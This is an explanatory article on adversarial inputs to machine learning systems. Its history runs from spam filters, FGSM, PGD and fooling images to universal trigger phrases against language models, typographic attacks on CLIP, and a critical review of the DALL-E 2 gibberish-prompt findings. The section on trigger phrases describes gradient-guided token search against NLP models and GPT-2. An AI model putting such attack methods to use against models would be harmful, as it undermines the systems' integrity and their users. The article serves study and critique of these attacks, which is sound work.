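# Adversarial inputs to text-to-image models and the DALL-E 2 gibberish prompts

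## How a text-to-image model turns a prompt into a picture

An adversarial input is one that someone deliberately chooses or builds to make a machine learning system behave in unintended ways. A much-discussed candidate is the string "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which means nothing to a human reader but made the image generator DALL-E 2 draw birds, as Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*.

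A text-to-image model takes a written description, called the prompt, and produces a picture to match it. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. A tokenizer splits the prompt into pieces, and a text encoder turns the pieces into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A network called the prior then generates a second vector, one that a picture fitting the prompt could have. A decoder produces a small picture from this second vector, and two more networks enlarge it. The version OpenAI released to users had a somewhat modified architecture, longer training and a larger, filtered dataset, so the published design describes it only approximately.

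### Tokens

Neural networks work on numbers, so the model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed list. Early neural translation systems used lists of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and had to handle any other word separately, for example by looking it up in a dictionary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) removed the need for this with byte-pair encoding, adapted from a 1994 compression algorithm. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats this for as many merges as the designer wants. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

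To split a new word, the tokenizer cuts it into characters and applies the learned merges. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy list of four merges learned from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Here is what that list does to "wilowter", a word invented for this purpose, with an underscore marking the end of the word:

```
w  i  l  o  w  t  e  r  _     single characters
w  i  l  o  w  t  e  r_       merge r and _
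w  i  lo  w  t  e  r_         merge l and o
w  i  low  t  e  r_           merge lo and w
w  i  low  t  er_             merge e and r_
```

The result is five tokens, all in the vocabulary, for a word that appears nowhere in the training text. One token is an English word and another is a common English ending. The next stage therefore receives the nonsense string as a sequence of fragments, each of which appeared in the training data in its own contexts.

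The toy list would still fail on "z", which occurs in none of the four words. A tokenizer can avoid this failure by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer* reproduces the tokenizer that OpenAI published for CLIP, the model behind DALL-E 2's text encoder. The code converts the text to lower case, breaks it into bytes and then merges them. All 256 possible byte values are in the vocabulary, so every string has an encoding. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes the same method in a language model and notes that it removes the need for "unknown" tokens. The drawback is that the rest of the system no longer receives a marker showing that the input contained a word outside the tokenizer's list.

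Tokenization also hides spelling, because the network receives one number per token rather than the letters inside it. Ramesh and colleagues think this contributes to DALL-E 2's difficulty in drawing legible words, since the model can learn to draw a token only from training images that show it written out.

### CLIP and the comparison of texts with images

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which consists of a text encoder and an image encoder. Each produces an embedding, a vector that stands for a text or an image, and both kinds of embedding live in the same space. The measure of closeness in that space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

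cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the dot product of the vectors and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so the score depends only on the vectors' directions. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For each batch the training program computes the similarity of every image with every text, which comes to more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. It then adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. After enough batches, a photograph of a sparrow and the words "a photo of a sparrow" lie in nearly the same direction. (DALL-E 2 uses a larger CLIP that OpenAI trained on roughly 650 million images.)

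The training objective covers only texts that occur as captions. A string that never accompanied an image still gets an embedding, because the encoder computes one from whatever tokens it receives. That embedding has a direction, so it lies closer to some images than to others. The training objective doesn't specify which images those should be, and the space has no region reserved for nonsense.

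Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested which pieces of a word or phrase carry its concept in newer image generators. They ran a whole prompt through the text encoder, kept the output vectors of chosen tokens, replaced all the others with the vectors of empty filler, and looked at what the generator drew. The word "pelican" splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" was enough to produce a pelican. In 89% of cases across the test set, at least one token's vector was enough to produce the whole item. The encoder had already mixed information from neighbouring pieces into these vectors before the swap, so the result does not show that "lic" itself means pelican. It does show that the vector for a piece of text no reader would take for a word can carry a concept. The main results come from a generator with a different text encoder, T5, although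 the general pattern held in a CLIP-based one.

### From embedding to picture

The prior and the decoder in DALL-E 2 are both diffusion models. Ramesh and colleagues also tried another type of prior, which did worse. Developers train a diffusion model on pictures by adding random noise to real ones and having a network predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

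A caption leaves most of a picture open: "a dog in a field" fits any number of dogs and fields. The prior deals with this by sampling. Given a caption y, it generates one of the many image embeddings z that could go with it, and the decoder then generates a picture x from that embedding. In symbols:

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The last factor, the probability of an image embedding given the caption, comes from the prior, and the factor before it comes from the decoder. Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the prior helps by feeding text embeddings directly into a decoder trained on image embeddings. They compared the results using FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images where lower is better. Skipping the prior gave a score of 16.55, while the full model scored 7.99. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start scored 9.16, so the prior helps but isn't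 essential.

The decoder produces a 64 by 64 pixel image in 250 steps. Two upsamplers then enlarge it, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024. Neither upsampler receives the caption, so the prompt's influence on the picture ends once the 64 by 64 image is finished.

The prior receives an encoding of the caption as well as the CLIP text embedding, and the decoder has its own text encoder. The decoder's architecture comes from an earlier OpenAI model described in *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). Ramesh and colleagues kept the decoder's text encoder in the hope that it would catch aspects of language that CLIP misses, but found that it helped little. When they gave the decoder only the caption, with the CLIP embedding blanked out, the pictures were clearly the worst of those they compared, though the decoder had little training in that condition. A prompt probably influences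 DALL-E 2's pictures mostly through CLIP, but an explanation of an odd prompt that considers only CLIP's text encoder could still miss part of the cause.

### Guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its caption rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supplied the usual remedy. During training, the developers blank out the caption for a share of the examples (a fifth of them in GLIDE's final round of training), so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a caption. During generation, the program asks for both predictions at every step and combines them. In the form that Nichol and colleagues use for captions:

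ε̂(xₜ | c) = ε(xₜ | ∅) + s · (ε(xₜ | c) − ε(xₜ | ∅))

Here xₜ is the unfinished picture at step t, c is the caption and ∅ is an empty caption. The first term on the right is the noise the network predicts without a caption, which steers towards any plausible picture. The expression in brackets is the difference the caption makes to that prediction. The guidance scale s multiplies this difference, and ε̂ is the resulting prediction. At s = 0 the caption has no effect, and at s = 1 the program uses the ordinary prediction with the caption. Values above 1 exaggerate the caption's effect. If the prediction for some pixel is 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.5. Higher settings make the pictures cleaner and closer to the caption, but less varied.

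An earlier method, classifier guidance, pushed the emerging picture in whatever direction made a separate image classifier more confident of the desired label. Ho and Salimans pointed out that this can be seen as an adversarial attack on the classifier, and that good scores on classifier-based quality measures might partly come from fooling classifiers. Their replacement, classifier-free guidance, works without a separate classifier.

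In GLIDE, raising the guidance scale makes the pictures for a prompt more alike in colour, size and camera angle. In DALL-E 2, raising the decoder's guidance scale improves lighting and shadow but hardly changes the content, because the image embedding has already fixed it. If a nonsense string produces a bird in DALL-E 2, the image embedding most likely already encoded a bird before the decoder started generating the picture.

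### Why a picture always comes out

The sampling procedure that Ho and Salimans give draws random noise, runs a fixed number of denoising steps with the guided prediction, and returns the result. It doesn't check whether the caption makes sense, and it always returns a picture. The earlier stages also produce an output for every input. The tokenizer turns any string into tokens, the text encoder turns any sequence of tokens into a vector, and the prior turns any such vector into an image embedding. Every caption in the training data comes with a picture, so the data contain no examples where the right output is no picture.

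DALL-E 2's prior generates two candidate image embeddings and keeps the one that better fits the prompt, as measured by its dot product with the text embedding. Because this step only ranks the candidates, the model uses the better one even if both fit badly.

If a nonsense prompt hardly changes the network's prediction, the bracketed difference in the guidance formula is close to zero and the picture resembles one made with no prompt. When the prompt does change the prediction, guidance amplifies the change exactly as it would for a real word. The user gets a finished picture either way, with no indication that the prompt was meaningless. A provider can add a safety filter to the pipeline, but the filter checks for forbidden content and would not flag a harmless nonsense word.

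### Stable Diffusion and later generators

Stable Diffusion, another image generator from 2022, uses the method described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A separate network first learns to compress pictures into a smaller grid of numbers and to restore them. The diffusion model denoises only the compressed grid, which saves a lot of computation, and a single pass at the end turns the grid back into pixels. Unlike DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion has no prior and generates no CLIP image embedding.

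The text enters through cross-attention, which lets each region of the grid draw on the vectors of the prompt's tokens, weighted by how well region and token match. According to Wolfram's *Stable Diffusion V1*, the first version uses the "non-pooled" output of a CLIP text encoder, meaning one vector per token instead of a single vector for the whole prompt. Each fragment of a made-up word can therefore influence the picture directly. Like DALL-E 2, the model has no output for "not understood".

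In 2025 and 2026, some generators use diffusion, while others use related methods or produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Many have replaced or supplemented CLIP. Of the generators that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the FLUX models rely mainly on the language model T5 and SANA on the language model Gemma, while SDXL-Turbo still uses CLIP.

For strange prompts, the bigger change is probably in what happens before the prompt reaches the image model. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes prompt rewriting, in which a language model first expands or clarifies the user's words, as already widely adopted. It adds a rewriter that reasons about the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can reason over a prompt and search the web before drawing, along with classifiers that refuse some requests outright. Those classifiers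 check for policy violations, not whether a prompt is meaningful. A language model that processes the prompt first could in principle ask the user about a nonsense word, or replace it with a guess without telling them. If it replaces the word, the user's original string may never reach the image model, so applying findings about the 2022 pipeline to such systems is risky without new tests.

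## Adversarial inputs before text-to-image models, 2004 to 2021

People were building inputs to defeat machine learning systems well before text-to-image models existed, and spam filters were an early target. A simple learned filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is common in spam and negative if it is common in ordinary mail. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and an advertisement scores 5. The spammer can keep the advertisement as it is and add two words with a weight of −1 each, such as "meeting" and "regards". The total falls to 3, and the message gets through.

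At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that an attacker could automate the search for such words by using one learning filter to defeat another. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and others pointed out that inserting "good words" could defeat linear filters in general, which just add up weighted inputs. Many researchers hoped that more complicated models, including neural networks, would hold up better. That hope lasted until about 2013, when Battista Biggio and others published the first gradient-based attacks on such models. A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly.

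### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a weakness in image classifiers, models that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network then gave the wrong label. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

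To find one, they started from a picture x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. The exact solution is hard to find when f is a neural network, so they used a standard optimisation program to approximate it. This method worked on every network and picture they tried. In one demonstration, they altered unrelated pictures so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

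Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, because the effect depends on the direction of the change, and a random direction is almost never harmful. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. When they added noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size brought the accuracy to zero.

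The altered pictures also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. A small network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool a larger one, but none of the digits with somewhat larger random noise. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures. This property, called transfer, matters for security because it helps black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. They can't use the target model's internal weights, as a white-box attacker can, but they can build an input on a model of their own and then try it on the target.

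### The fast gradient sign method

Early guesses blamed the effect of such tiny changes on the extreme complexity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the networks are too simple, because they behave too much like the old linear spam filters.

Take a linear model that computes a score w · x, the sum of every input multiplied by its weight. Adding a change η to the input gives

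w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If the attacker may shift each input by at most ε, the best choice is to shift every input by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then raises the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total increase is ε · m · n.

With 1,000 inputs, a shift of 0.01 each and weights averaging 0.5 in size, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a rise from −2 to 3 takes the probability from 12% to 95%. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift at random instead, most of the shifts would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.16. For the same shift per input, the total effect grows with the number of inputs, and pictures have many pixels.

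A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but its gradient at a given picture plays the same part. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the sign of each value in the gradient. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the method needs far less computation than the search Szegedy and colleagues had used.

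On MNIST with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For GoogLeNet, a classifier of ordinary photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues showed an example with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

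The method's success was their main evidence for the linear explanation. They also found that wrong labels persist over a wide range of ε once the direction is right, which counts against Szegedy and colleagues' earlier description of adversarial examples as isolated "pockets". Linearity would also help explain transfer, because different networks trained on the same task would learn roughly the same weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

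Later measurements ruled out the strict version of the linear explanation, though the attack works regardless. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, and the strict version assumes that a picture and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a path in the adversarial direction crosses more pieces than a path in a random one. A network could still behave almost linearly overall if those pieces have similar slopes, so the looser idea that the effects of many small changes add up may well still hold.

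### Projected gradient descent

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting picture, which may be a poor guide even a short distance away. The obvious improvement is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this repeated version, called projected gradient descent, the centre of their work:

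xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the range's edge. If the limit ε is 0.03, the step α is 0.01, and a pixel starts at 0.50, three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient at that pixel changes sign between steps, the pixel's value starts moving in the other direction, which the one-step method does not allow.

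Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places but at very similar values of the loss. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That made the method useful for defence as well, since a network that withstands it should also withstand weaker attacks. They trained networks to solve

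min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a permitted change and y for the correct label. The inner part is the attacker looking for the worst change, and the outer part is the developer adjusting the weights to limit the damage. The resulting networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both figures hold only for changes within the chosen limit ε. They give no assurance about a picture that an attacker has rotated, or drawn from scratch.

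### Fooling images

All of these attacks start from a real picture, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random noise or simple generated patterns. They produced what they called fooling images, which mean nothing to a person but which a classifier labels with near certainty.

An evolutionary algorithm produced most of the pictures. The program keeps the highest-scoring picture so far for each label, makes a random change to one of them, and runs the classifier on the result. If the new picture scores higher for any label than the current best, it replaces that picture. The program uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. Within 50 generations, it had pictures for each of the ten digits that look like static but that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

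AlexNet, which classifies photographs, was harder to fool. When the program changed pixels one by one, it reached a median confidence of 21.59% across AlexNet's 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, although it found pictures with at least 99% confidence for 45 of them. When it evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contain some feature of the labelled object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A person who already knows the label can often guess why the classifier chose it, but would not have thought of it from the picture alone. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but the search selected only for features that distinguished one label from the others.

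Part of the explanation lies in the last step of the classifier. The network computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across its list of labels. If the list contains only the ten digits, the classifier has to label a photograph of a shoe as a digit, because it has no output for "none of these". *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) points out that a network forced to make a prediction will naturally give a meaningless pattern some label, and that the high confidence is more telling than the fact that it gives a label.

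Linearity may explain the classifier's confidence. The forced choice doesn't, since a classifier could spread its probability evenly over the list. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into a probability of 67% for the top label. An input far from the training data can produce scores ten times as large, and 20, 10 and 0 give the top label more than 99.99%. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by feeding a digit classifier 10,000 samples of random noise, without searching for ones that would fool it. It gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases. When they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, which allowed the classifier to reject all ten, the rate was still 68%. The forced choice therefore accounts for part of the problem, and overconfidence for most of the rest. One kind of network that is confident only near its training examples made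 no such errors, but such networks generalise poorly.

The labels were also unevenly distributed. Of the noise samples that the digit classifier mislabelled, 45.3% got the label 5 and none got 8. The labels for meaningless inputs aren't random because they depend on how training happened to divide up the space of possible inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a label for nonsense and training on examples of it. This failed for digits, where the algorithm still found new fooling images at 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of adding the latest ones to the training set. The nonsense label helped a great deal for photographs, where the median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the nonsense class. It had largely learned to recognise the output of that drawing method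 rather than meaningless images in general.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the underlying problem was the type of model. A classifier learns how probable each label is given a picture, but not how probable the picture is. A model that learned both could assign low confidence to its label when the input was improbable. They could not test this on photographs with the models then available. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such model on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, and it misclassified 97.5% of them, so modelling the input is not enough by itself. The image generators of 2022 don't solve the problem for prompts, since they learn which pictures are probable given a caption, not which captions are probable.

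### Trigger phrases in text

These attacks are difficult to apply to text because tokens are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly, for example from 0.50 to 0.51, but has to replace one whole token with another.

The gradient still helps, because the model turns each token into an embedding before doing anything else. The attacker computes how the loss would change if the embedding moved a little, and then looks through the vocabulary for a token that lies in a useful direction. For a current token with embedding e and a candidate with embedding e′, the estimated change in the loss is

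(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is now the gradient with respect to e. The estimate is rough, since two tokens can lie far apart, so the attacker tries out the most promising candidates on the model, keeps the best, and repeats.

Eric Wallace and others used a search of this type in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), where NLP stands for natural language processing. A universal trigger is a short phrase that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text it accompanies. The attacker looks for a phrase that works across many different inputs, not just one sentence. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already described a similar attack on image classifiers, in which a single, almost invisible pattern makes a classifier mislabel most photographs and also works on other networks. According to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026),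 adding one word could make a model that judges the tone of a text classify a negative passage as positive. Wallace and his co-authors also attacked question answering and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI.

The phrases tend to be gibberish because the search updates the tokens separately and nothing in the loss rewards grammar or sense. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) treats this as a weakness, since people notice the phrases easily. By 2021, other researchers were generating whole triggers at once to make them read more naturally. The weakness matters if a person reads the film review containing the nonsense, but not if a program is sorting thousands of reviews unread. The gibberish here is attached to a meaningful text, so people can still say what the right answer is.

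### Typographic attacks on CLIP

An attack on CLIP published in March 2021 needed no search. CLIP can also serve as a classifier, in which case a program computes embeddings of a picture and several candidate labels, then picks the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined what individual units inside CLIP respond to. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

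A unit that reacts the same way to a thing and to its written name is easy to exploit. OpenAI showed that dollar signs placed over a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. In the best-known example, which the news site The Decoder described at the time, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It works on photographs of real objects and requires only pen and paper.

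CLIP probably behaves this way because it was trained on captioned pictures. The words on a sign or package often appear in the caption too, so reading them helps match the picture to its caption. The answer for the apple is also arguably not entirely wrong, since the word "iPod" is in the picture and the list of labels has no entry for an apple with a note on it. CLIP had to pick something from that list, as the digit classifier did when given noise. Better-worded labels reduce these errors considerably, which suggests that the embedding records both the fruit and the note.

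### What counts as an adversarial input

By then the original definition, from 2013, no longer covered what researchers were studying. Under that definition, an adversarial example is a small change to an input that the model otherwise handles correctly. Nobody needs to check what the right answer is, because a change that people cannot see cannot turn a picture of a bus into a picture of an ostrich. But the definition leaves out fooling images and spam, since a spammer may write the whole message from scratch.

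In 2017 Goodfellow and others proposed a much wider definition, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted. It covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". An input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and it doesn't have to look like anything in particular or resemble any other input. The difficulty is now in deciding what counts as a "mistake", since the word assumes that there was a right answer.

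Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by having people decide the right answer. They proposed a contest in which one side builds a classifier for birds and bicycles and the other may submit any picture, whether altered, rotated or newly made. An attack succeeds only if every human judge agrees that the picture plainly shows one of the two and the classifier confidently gives the other as its answer. The classifier may decline to answer, so long as it gets at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures right. A defence that survived 90 days would win the main prize. Static that the classifier labels "bird" would not count as a successful attack, because the judges would not agree on what it shows.

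The definitions give different verdicts on the cases above, if one extends the contest's rule about human judges to other tasks.

| Case | Small change to a correctly handled input (2013) | Any input designed to cause a mistake (2017) | Any input, if people agree on the right answer (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam padded with "good words" | No, the additions are plain to see | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph with invisible pixel changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
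| Static labelled as a digit | No, there is no original picture | Yes, if any digit is a mistake | No |
| Review with a nonsense trigger phrase | Only if a few added words count as small | Yes | Yes, if readers still agree on the tone |
| Apple with a note reading "iPod" | No, the note is plain to see | Yes | Yes, if the judges all say "apple" |

Gilmer and colleagues were less concerned with the word than with the research it had produced. Well over fifty papers proposed defences against small pixel changes, many of them in the name of security, and almost none described an attacker who would have reason to keep the changes small. They asked for a realistic threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. On that last point they distinguished several situations:

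- The attacker gets a particular input and may change it only in ways nobody can detect.
- The attacker gets a particular input and must preserve its content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film it to escape detection, and the viewers won't mind.
- The attacker may submit anything that wouldn't arouse suspicion, such as a disguise that passes both a face-recognition camera and a guard.
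- The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malicious software has to run.
- The attacker may submit anything whatever, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no convincing example. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to deceive a self-driving car. They argued that a vandal could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also objected to the usual mathematical measure of a small change, because shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but counts as a large change for most pictures. They accepted that there are scientific reasons to study small changes, but disputed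 the claim that this work made real systems safer.

One attack on voice assistants resembles a nonsense prompt more closely than any pixel-based attack does. Researchers produced sounds that people hear as unintelligible noise but that the assistants carry out as commands. Although the sounds mean nothing to a listener, the device clearly errs by obeying them, because its owner never asked it to do anything.

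The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy meant to standardize the vocabulary. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones. For predictive systems, it uses "adversarial example" in a sense close to that of 2013. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a trained model to produce an adversarial example, which resembles the original but changes the prediction as the attacker wishes. The taxonomy classifies attackers by their knowledge as white-box, black-box or, for everything in between, grey-box.

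The list of attacks on generative systems has no entry for evasion. An attack that a user makes through a system's ordinary inputs is a "direct prompting attack", and it is also a "jailbreak" if its purpose is to get around restrictions on the output. The taxonomy also groups attacks by the harm they do. An integrity violation forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. Misuse enablement means getting past the owner's restrictions on the system's use. The taxonomy excludes failures that come from design flaws and need no adversary, such as inaccuracy. Whether it covers a nonsense prompt that yields a harmless picture therefore depends largely on what the system was intended to do with nonsense.

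## The DALL-E 2 gibberish prompts of May and June 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited number of trusted users. On 18 May, OpenAI announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Users could type a prompt and see the resulting pictures, but they had no access to the model's weights or embeddings.

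At the end of May 2022, Giannis Daras, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, announced on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had a "secret language". He and Alexandros Dimakis, from the same university, described the findings in a short paper. They had the same access as any other user, so their method was black-box, in the terms used for attacks on classifiers.

### Garbled writing in the pictures

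The work started from DALL-E 2's known difficulty with drawing legible text, which Ramesh and colleagues had shown with the prompt "A sign that says deep learning". They suspected that this was partly because the tokenizer hides spelling from the network, and partly because a CLIP embedding doesn't record precisely how the words in a picture are spelled.

DALL-E 2 also produced garbled writing when users hadn't asked for any text. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) asked for pictures of Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI. The model added captions to some of the pictures, and all the captions were gibberish.

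Daras and Dimakis claimed that this writing is not random. Their first example is the prompt "An image of the word airplane", which often produces a picture with gibberish on it. They reported that when they submitted the gibberish as a new prompt, the model "frequently produces airplanes".

### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Ask DALL-E 2 for a picture that should contain writing, for example by mentioning subtitles.
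2. Read the writing in the picture and type it out.
3. Submit some or all of it as a new prompt.
4. Look at the new pictures and decide what they show.

The best-known strings came from the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", which produced an image containing gibberish text. Daras and Dimakis submitted one word from that text, "Vicootes", as its own prompt and got images of dishes with vegetables. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", from the same image, then gave them images of birds. They light-heartedly suggested that the farmers were talking about birds disturbing their vegetables.

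In another example, they asked for "Two whales talking about food, with subtitles". They read the text in the resulting picture as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea". When they used that text as a prompt, DALL-E 2 produced pictures of seafood, and they concluded that the whales were talking about their food.

A person has to make several decisions in this process, starting with what the letters are. According to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, many of the characters were so distorted that reading them took some interpretation. The published spellings are also inconsistent. Daras's web page about the project has "Apoploe vesrreaitars" in its description of the farmers experiment and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" everywhere else. It also drops a word from the whales' text, giving "Wa ch zod rea". These may be typos, but the tokenizer turns each spelling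 into a different sequence of tokens, so someone repeating the experiment needs to know exactly which string produced which pictures.

The experimenter also chooses which words to submit. "Vicootes" was submitted alone, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as a pair, and the whales' text as a single prompt. Each way of dividing a text gives another chance of finding a string that works.

The last decision is whether the new pictures match the original prompts. Vegetables match the farmers prompt, which mentions them, but birds don't. Daras and Dimakis came up with a link between birds and farmers after seeing the result, and they could have done the same for tractors, rain or sheep. Seafood is a better match for the prompt about whales and food, but fish, the open sea or almost any meal could also have counted as a match.

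The experiment mixes the idea that a particular nonsense string reliably makes DALL-E 2 draw a particular subject with the idea that the writing in a picture is related to the prompt behind it. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is the best evidence for the first idea but hardly supports the second, because the original prompt didn't mention birds.

### Combining strings and changing the style

If a string works like a word, it should keep its effect inside a longer prompt. Daras and Dimakis tested this by combining strings with each other and with style instructions. They also used another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which they took to mean bugs or pests. The table lists their main results.

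| Prompt | What the pictures showed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Dishes with vegetables | No rate given |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Seafood | No rate given |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds, sometimes other flying creatures | Most attempts, total not given |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs, otherwise various other animals | Bugs about half the time |
| painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais | A painting of a bird | No rate given |
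| Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Birds eating bugs | No rate given |

The last prompt is weaker evidence than it seems. It drew the most attention because it looks like a sentence in a foreign language that the model can interpret, but "eating" is plain English, and a bird photographed while eating often has an insect in its beak. If DALL-E 2 responded only to "bird" and "eating", it could still produce many of the same pictures without any contribution from the "Contarra" string. Testing "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating" would show how much the second string adds. Swapping the two strings would be a harder test, since bugs rarely eat birds. DALL-E 2 might fail that test even with ordinary words, though, because Marcus and colleagues found that it had particular trouble with relationships between things.

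The style test is more convincing because "painting of" doesn't mention birds, so the bird in the painting must come from the gibberish. But the results also made the string's meaning less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as "birds", while the web page gives its meaning to the model as "something that flies". The looser meaning fits the pictures better, but only because Daras and Dimakis had already seen them. The same adjustment would make the less reliable string look reliable. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produces bugs only about half the time, but if the rest of the pictures show other animals, then it produces animals every time. A fair test would set the meaning first and then count how many new pictures fit it.

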